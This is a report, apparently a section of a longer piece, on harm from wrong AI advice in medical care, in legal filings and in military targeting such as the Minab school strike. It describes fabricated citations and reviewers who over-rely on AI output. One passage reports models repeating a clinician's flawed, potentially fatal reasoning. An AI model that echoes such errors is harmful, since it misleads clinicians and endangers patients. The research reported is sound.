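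In August 2026 ECRI began asking hospitals to report AI errors and near misses to its confidential network. By November it had received its first reports and had an FDA contract to help develop ways to track AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* describes a culture of blame that discourages health workers from reporting incidents of any kind. This is a problem for the network too, because a clinician who followed wrong advice would have to report their own mistake along with the AI's.

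### Harmful recommendations in tests

Researchers can count dangerous recommendations directly in tests. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Recommending a harmful action or leaving out a needed one counted as an error, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

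The latest results, from 2026, cover 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Harmful advice is easier to picture than an omission. One case describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to a specialist, while Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a cautious second attempt. A doctor can question that suggestion, but Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

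The omission figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The automated grader often penalised a system for not stating an action that its answer implied, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up that a doctor might add anyway. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe the selected cases and are not rates of harm in practice.

*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models, which all scored worse for harm by omission than for harmful acts. Their average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, where higher is worse, and none scored above 0.61 for harmful acts. The ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern, because an Opus model from Anthropic did the scoring and the Opus model under test had the lowest omission score.

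Sometimes the harmful idea starts with the doctor. Lopez and colleagues gave 21 models a clinician's flawed reasoning and found that the models could repeat its harmful next steps, including potentially fatal ones. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion may therefore see their own mistake apparently confirmed. However, the models often repeated these steps inconsistently. For 10 of the models, keeping only the steps that appeared in most of the model's repeated answers would have removed all the potentially fatal ones.

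Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%) to Kenyan clinics. Clinicians evidently stopped some of these recommendations, but 67, more than half, appeared in the final documentation in patients' records. These figures don't show whether the patients were harmed. In the later Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious events to the tool.

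### How much harm happens without AI?

Doctors also miss diagnoses and omit treatments when they work without AI. Wu and colleagues describe human error, especially diagnostic errors and omissions, as a substantial cause of illness and death. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians without AI got 27% of the diagnoses wrong, although those were difficult written cases and a wrong diagnosis does not always injure the patient.

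The right baseline for an AI tool is the rate of harm among similar patients whose clinicians work without it. A general estimate of deaths from misdiagnosis would be a poor substitute because it would mix emergencies with routine visits, and illnesses the tool handles well with ones it is never used for. Wu and colleagues included a comparison with a doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any AI system they tested, but few doctors would do nothing, so this is a very easy standard to meet.

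In a randomised experiment, 101 physicians wrote plans for the same kind of case, and those with AI scored modestly higher than those with conventional resources. Many physicians left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. In the Kenyan review, 115 visits had harmful recommendations, while in 118 visits an existing risk was fully mitigated. The two numbers do not simply cancel out, but counting only the visits with harmful recommendations would make the tool look purely dangerous.

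### What it would take to attribute an injury

Most people who receive medical advice are already ill, so a bad outcome after wrong advice might have happened anyway. In the study of Epic's second sepsis model, about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. If a patient who died had a low risk score, the score might have delayed treatment, or the infection might have been fatal regardless of treatment.

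In a hypothetical audit, 100 patients died after an AI system gave wrong advice. Clinicians followed the advice in 60 of these cases. In 30 of the 60, they would have decided correctly without it, and the correct decision would have saved six of those 30 patients. The advice therefore caused six deaths. A hospital that recorded only the advice and the deaths could not tell how many deaths the advice caused, from zero to all 100.

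In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a heart-screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list of what an incident report should contain. Most of it corresponds to a step in the example:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Was the advice wrong? | The AI's exact output, the software version and the patient data it used |
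| Did the clinician follow it? | The clinician's response and the action that came next |
| Would the clinician have decided differently without it? | The clinician's own view before seeing the advice |
| Would a better decision have helped? | The patient's condition at the time and the severity of the outcome |
| How common is the problem? | The number of patients for whom clinicians used the tool |

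An AI system can give advice that fits the data it received but is wrong for the patient, because a laboratory result was incomplete or a diagnosis was outdated. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association warns that a doctor may be unable to check these inputs. Unless the hospital saves the data the AI used, an investigator who opens the record a month later may see corrected data and not understand why the AI made such an obvious mistake.

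Sebin and Karaman Sebin's list does not include the clinician's view before seeing the AI's advice, which separates over-reliance from a mistake the clinician would have made anyway. Hospitals could not realistically record that view for every alert and draft, but they could ask for it in a random sample of high-risk decisions. They could also introduce a tool in some wards before others and compare outcomes. This would show whether the tool changed the overall rate of harm, even if nobody could tell which patients it had affected.

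## What has gone wrong in courts and consulting?

Lawyers, judges and consultants have all issued documents citing sources that an AI system invented or misdescribed. By 23 November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court decisions worldwide about such errors. New decisions seem to have become less frequent during 2026, but there is little evidence that punishing lawyers is the reason. Courts now also often see lawyers misdescribe real cases, which is harder to spot than citing invented ones.

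### How a false citation gets past review

An LLM can write a correctly formatted citation from patterns in its training text without looking anything up. One invented case in a Mississippi brief was "Miller v. City of Greenville, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971)". It has plausible parties, a volume and page in a real series of law reports, a court and a year. The volume and page may belong to a different case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, so a working link is weak evidence that the cited case exists.

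AI tools that search legal databases before answering also make mistakes. A 2025 article cited by the library found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, though newer versions may do better. Some people may not realise they are relying on AI. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case that came from an AI answer in an internet search.

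A colleague reviewing the draft usually assumes the author has read the sources, and the author may assume someone junior will check them. A citation also makes a claim more convincing, as it seemed to for the physicians who used CORA.

Checking citations properly is slow. Suppose a brief contains 40 of them. Confirming that each case exists takes 20 minutes in total, at 30 seconds per case. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the point could take ten minutes per case, or nearly seven hours in total, which may be more time than the AI saved. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the point.

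Pressure at work makes it tempting to skip checking AI output. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) cites a study of service workers who neglected to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 decisions

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

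Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Lawyers use Westlaw and Lexis to check whether a case is real, but according to the UNC Law Library, both databases initially included the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations, meaning false material generated by an AI system, in April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was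 suspected but not confirmed.

The database listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Many of the current 2,334 entries record only a warning, and most involve people representing themselves, so the total is much larger than the number of lawyers punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, including 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The total also excludes false citations that nobody noticed or that courts handled without a written decision.

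Charlotin does not consider the problem major. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Courts handle millions of cases a year, so he may well be right that caught errors are rare, but his data cannot show how many errors nobody caught.

### Fake cases on both sides in Mississippi

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, concerns a lawyer who sued a city over unpaid legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a local lawyer who shared responsibility for them. Three filings, two from the city and one from the plaintiff, cited six cases that did not exist.

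Both drafters had used AI without checking its output. The city's lead lawyer broke her firm's rule that lawyers must verify the software's results. She had also said the software was built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. The local lawyers did not know their colleagues had used AI, but neither had checked the filings that carried their signatures. One had previously let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't read.

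The judge was the first to notice, although the case had four lawyers and two opposing sides. She removed all four lawyers, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two drafters from her court's district for two years.

A Delaware federal case ended more leniently for the local lawyer. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules after AI-generated authorities appeared in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Under both rulings, a lawyer who signs a filing has a duty to check it, but the rulings differ on whether a lawyer who receives it late and signs without checking should be fined.

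### Real cases with false descriptions

In a Florida property dispute, the court found 46 hallucinations in two briefs by the same lawyer. At least 31 of them cited or quoted real cases for things that are not in those cases. For example, the lawyer cited one decision as authority on the rights of people who buy property in good faith. That decision was about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption, which is a tax or creditor protection.

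*Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026) describes how warnings failed to stop a lawyer from citing hallucinations. The bank's lawyers pointed out that one case he had cited to explain ratification did not contain the word. His next brief added 15 more hallucinations, including a case that did not exist. The court then gave him four days to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the supporting passage highlighted, which would have required him to open the sources. He did not respond for more than a month.

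The opinion quotes another appeals court's view that such inaccuracies may be more dangerous than outright fabrications, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The houseboat case would appear in a search and pass an automated check for fake citations.

A correction can leave this kind of error in place. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a business case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

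The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but, because of the firm's policy and training, did not hold the firm jointly responsible.

### Judges' own orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit, and his opinion included false quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In both cases, the losing side's lawyers pointed out the errors.

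Senator Chuck Grassley published the judges' explanations that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used another AI tool, Perplexity. Both judges said their offices had released the drafts before the usual review.

A judge can also adopt a lawyer's false citation. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. An error in an order does more damage than one in a brief, because the order takes effect immediately and other lawyers may cite it as law.

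Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office told staff to verify AI output and cautioned against letting AI decide cases. According to Brinsa, a New York bill introduced in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on important fabricated legal authority, including a materially false description of a real case.

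### What court rules now require

Since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida confirms by doing so that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Florida appeals court said this requirement only made an existing duty more explicit, because lawyers already had to certify that they had read their filings and had good grounds for them. Rule 11 sets a similar requirement in federal courts.

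Other courts ask parties about their use of AI. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rules, lists one order that requires parties to name the tool, identify the passages it helped draft and confirm that the material is accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but did not adopt a rule on certifying AI use, according to Vaquill AI.

Florida's approach seems better suited to the problem because a lawyer who copies a fake case from a search page may not know they have any AI use to disclose, but can still check whether the case exists. Disclosure can help a judge identify which filings deserve a closer look, but it doesn't correct false citations.

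### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Consultants have made the same mistakes. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found that it cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

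Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. But Rudge noted that the new version often replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. A recommendation can be right even if its footnote is false, but the client paid for a conclusion drawn from evidence, and adding sources afterwards cannot show that the authors had relied on any.

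Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI...*, describes similar trouble at another large consulting firm in June 2026.

### Why law catches errors that other fields miss

Mistakes are easier to catch in law than in most fields because opponents gain by finding them and most of the sources are public. The defendants in the Delaware business case checked the plaintiffs' brief because they wanted to win. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, the school district's lawyers also found two nonexistent cases and a nonexistent quotation in the other side's briefs.

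Neither advantage guarantees that anyone will check, as the Mississippi case shows. An opponent may be careless or have no lawyer, or may find it easier to answer the argument than to look up every case. But the judge or the judge's staff may still catch an error that the opponent misses.

Usually no opposing party reads a consulting report, and many reports stay private. Rudge could check Deloitte's sources only because the department had published the report, and he recognised the fake book because he knew the supposed author's work.

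Scientific papers cite public sources, but often no reader has a strong motive to check every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Courts may therefore look worse than other fields partly because they find and publish more of their errors.

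### Who bore the consequences

Lawyers receive the formal punishment, which is usually modest. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer entries with a recorded dollar amount, and the largest was about $110,000. These figures include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal fees. A referral to a disciplinary body may harm a lawyer far more.

Clients can lose much more than their lawyers do, even when the clients had no part in the mistake. In the Mississippi case, the judge cancelled the trial and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (Berg, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal over a lawyer's error-filled briefs. *Beyond the Mirage* (New York State Bar Association) describes a New York trademark case in which the court entered a default judgment as punishment,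 so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits.

Opponents spend money answering arguments that have no basis. The Florida court ordered the lawyer to personally pay the bank's costs of answering his brief, fined him $1,500 and barred him from charging his clients for either. Courts also lose time. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who is concerned about the reputations of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

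Some clients are not harmed by the errors. The plaintiffs in the Delaware business case won their fee dispute despite the flawed brief. The Florida court decided the appeal on corrected briefs, so the clients there lost because their arguments lacked merit.

### Have sanctions slowed the errors?

Charlotin's quarterly counts, as Robert reported them on 23 November, show a decline:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
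|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. In May he estimated a steady 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. His count for the first quarter has since reached 462. If the third-quarter figure grows by a similar proportion, most or all of the fall since the start of the year will disappear. Among US lawyers, Vaquill AI counted 207 entries for all of 2025 and 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

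If lawyers are using AI much more, even a flat count of caught errors would be progress. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of one California county, where the estimated share of lawyers' complaints showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If use grew similarly elsewhere, the number of caught errors per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Sanctions may have helped too, but they became common while the tools were improving, so it is impossible to tell from the counts how much each contributed. Individual cases give some reason to doubt that sanctions helped. Two months after apologising at the Mississippi hearing, one of the drafters filed hallucinated cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. The Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat his mistake, then cited nonexistent cases in the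 next sentence.

The counts could also fall because the remaining errors are harder to find. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If better tools stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, fewer errors will reach Charlotin's database even if judges read just as many false statements of law.

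## What has gone wrong in military targeting?

On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the site as part of a naval base, and an AI-supported targeting system reportedly recommended attacking it. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the strike would have happened without the system, because the official investigation is unpublished. Targeting errors are much harder to trace than false citations in court, because the records are secret and the people harmed get no chance to object. There is no good public evidence on whether such systems have raised or lowered civilian deaths overall.

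### How Maven works

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018 after protests. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the system. Computer vision software, trained on huge amounts of drone and satellite imagery, picks out objects such as vehicles. A single display then combines those detections with radar, satellite images, drone video and written reports.

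The system has more than 20,000 users and draws on over 150 data sources, according to Dataconomy. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions required. LLMs such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. Staff plan the strike by clicking and dragging in the same program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. People still approve each strike, and neither the military nor Palantir has signalled that it wants to change that.

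How a recommendation goes wrong depends on the target. Maven relies on computer vision to find moving vehicles. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do better. For a fixed building, the recommendation depends much more on a database entry that an analyst may have written years ago. Better image recognition won't catch an error in that entry unless someone compares it with a recent image.

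Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong attack. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software found a real vehicle but could not show who was in it.

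### What human review is for

A reviewer has to establish that a site matches its description in the record, that it is a lawful military target, and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. Any of these can change after an analyst adds the site to a list.

Albergotti describes how the military usually handles targets it selects in advance. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images for changes. Because they request the comparison only when they are already suspicious, they may miss a change that nothing else would reveal.

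Targets are harder to review when there are many of them. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds or less. Reviewers had longer than that to check each target because many had been on the list for years, but the older an entry is, the more it needs rechecking.

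Suppose a team needs two hours to recheck a site properly. To recheck 1,000 sites in 48 hours, the military would need about 42 teams working around the clock. If software then lets planners propose three times as many sites and the number of teams stays the same, each site gets 40 minutes, even though a human still approves every strike. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

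Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza describes some of the shortest known reviews of AI advice. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

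If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have cleared hardly any of the men among them. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. That may well have been the rule, but it isn't evidence of what officers did under pressure.

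### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building was once inside the base. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

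The US had several chances to notice the school. According to a US press report from 19 September, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Albergotti adds that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

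The strike came on the first day of the war. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. CENTCOM had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a source quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

Bloomberg later published a much fuller account, citing people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its main findings. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions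 about their team's role.

Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, staff showed the omission form of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance, when Palantir did not consider such warnings its job.

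CNN's sources describe a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true. A platform can warn that an entry is old without warning that the building is now a school, and the officials who ignored the warnings may not be the staff who trusted Maven. But the remedy depends on which failure mattered more. Better software might help staff who wait for a warning that never comes, but officials who ignore warnings would probably ignore better ones too.

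Reported death tolls range from 157 to 182. The UN's fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes, while a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, 182 in all, according to Egypt Independent. In March, WRTV reported 165 deaths, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175. Some of the confusion may come from sources using 168 for different counts, some for the total and others for the number of children.

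The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

### What is still disputed

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like the school. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be largely true, because analysts could have put the school on the list and Maven could then have selected it. In that case, Maven would have passed on the analysts' error and brought a strike closer. Bloomberg's account of Maven's role is probably more reliable, since its sources had been involved in the review. They were anonymous, though, and officials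 under investigation have an interest in blaming software.

No public source names the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. That was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation. It is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which did not allege that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that anyone checked the target independently, because the person who made the decision may have seen only a recommendation and a record that agreed with it, both based on the same old entry.

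The old data could certainly have led to the strike without AI, but whether it would have is the hardest question. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at its previous address. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that attributes the strike to an outdated entry combined with a much faster targeting process, rather than to an LLM.

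If Maven had not sped up the work, planners might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left the school off the list, or a reviewer might have had time to look at a current image. But a deliberate target next to a naval base is an obvious choice for the first day of a war, and reviewers had already overlooked the change for years when there was no rush. An investigator could better judge whether speed mattered with the target list from before Maven processed it, Maven's ranking of the site, and a log of how long each reviewer spent on the site.

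The Pentagon has published none of this. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the investigation's results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that CENTCOM received an independent investigation's findings in April, but an official said the causes needed further examination because the mistakes went back years. By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One of CNN's sources said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation.

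A Defense Department official said in July that the investigation was continuing. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released anything since the elections.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous on average. Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, tried to find out by looking at one of the first places where the US military used Maven. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the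 deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes in the first period that this could be due to chance.

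Maven was designed to find more targets faster, so it would be expected to increase strikes. But shortly before its introduction, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes would probably have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without Maven.

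Airwars can't separate the effects. It would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first generation of Maven's models detected objects with under 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes under 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there.

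Shabibi writes in the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to people who claim it did, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm either, because deaths per strike might have risen even further under the looser rules without Maven.

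### Could AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Minab is the best argument for more AI in targeting. Public maps, business listings and satellite images all contained clues that the building was a school, and software can search such sources for thousands of sites far faster than analysts can. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

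In a hypothetical target list of 10,000 buildings, 100 no longer have any military use. Software flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 495. Analysts can then examine 575 buildings closely instead of skimming 10,000. But the software misses the other 20 of the 100. If reviewers treat unflagged buildings as cleared, as some CENTCOM staff reportedly did with Maven, those 20 may get less scrutiny than before.

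CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. CENTCOM could test its AI tools on old target lists that include known schools and hospitals, and count how many the tools miss. No such results are public. Palantir says that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its statement to Airwars and The Intercept, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, included no figures.

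Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he argues have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, despite some horrific ones. The comparison leaves out the number of strikes, a problem he raises himself. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but commanders carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

Fighting in the Iran war was still going on in late November, almost nine months after the first 1,000 targets. So far, the war does not support the idea that more strikes could save lives by ending a war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

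## Which checks catch wrong advice?

Warnings about a particular piece of advice have the most encouraging evidence so far. In a trial with planted errors, physicians who saw such warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. General reminders that AI makes mistakes have helped less, and training has not been enough on its own. Earlier experiments showed that citations and explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Asking experts to decide before they see the advice gives them something to compare it with, but the AI may agree with them if it sees their answer. Every check also takes time and leads experts to reject some right advice, so some checks do more harm than good.

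### Deciding before seeing the advice

An expert who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's will notice if the two differ, but one who reads the AI's first may never think of another. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's suggestions and then wrote their own answer. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary references such as Google and medical databases, and then gave the AI both the case and their answer. The AI returned its own analysis and a table of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed,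 with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or changed their answer.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

Both AI groups did clearly better than the group using the usual references. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions a clinician would act on.

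This is weak evidence that showing the AI's advice first is safer, because physicians could have improved just by more often following an AI that outperformed them. The trial included no planted errors and was not designed to measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice.

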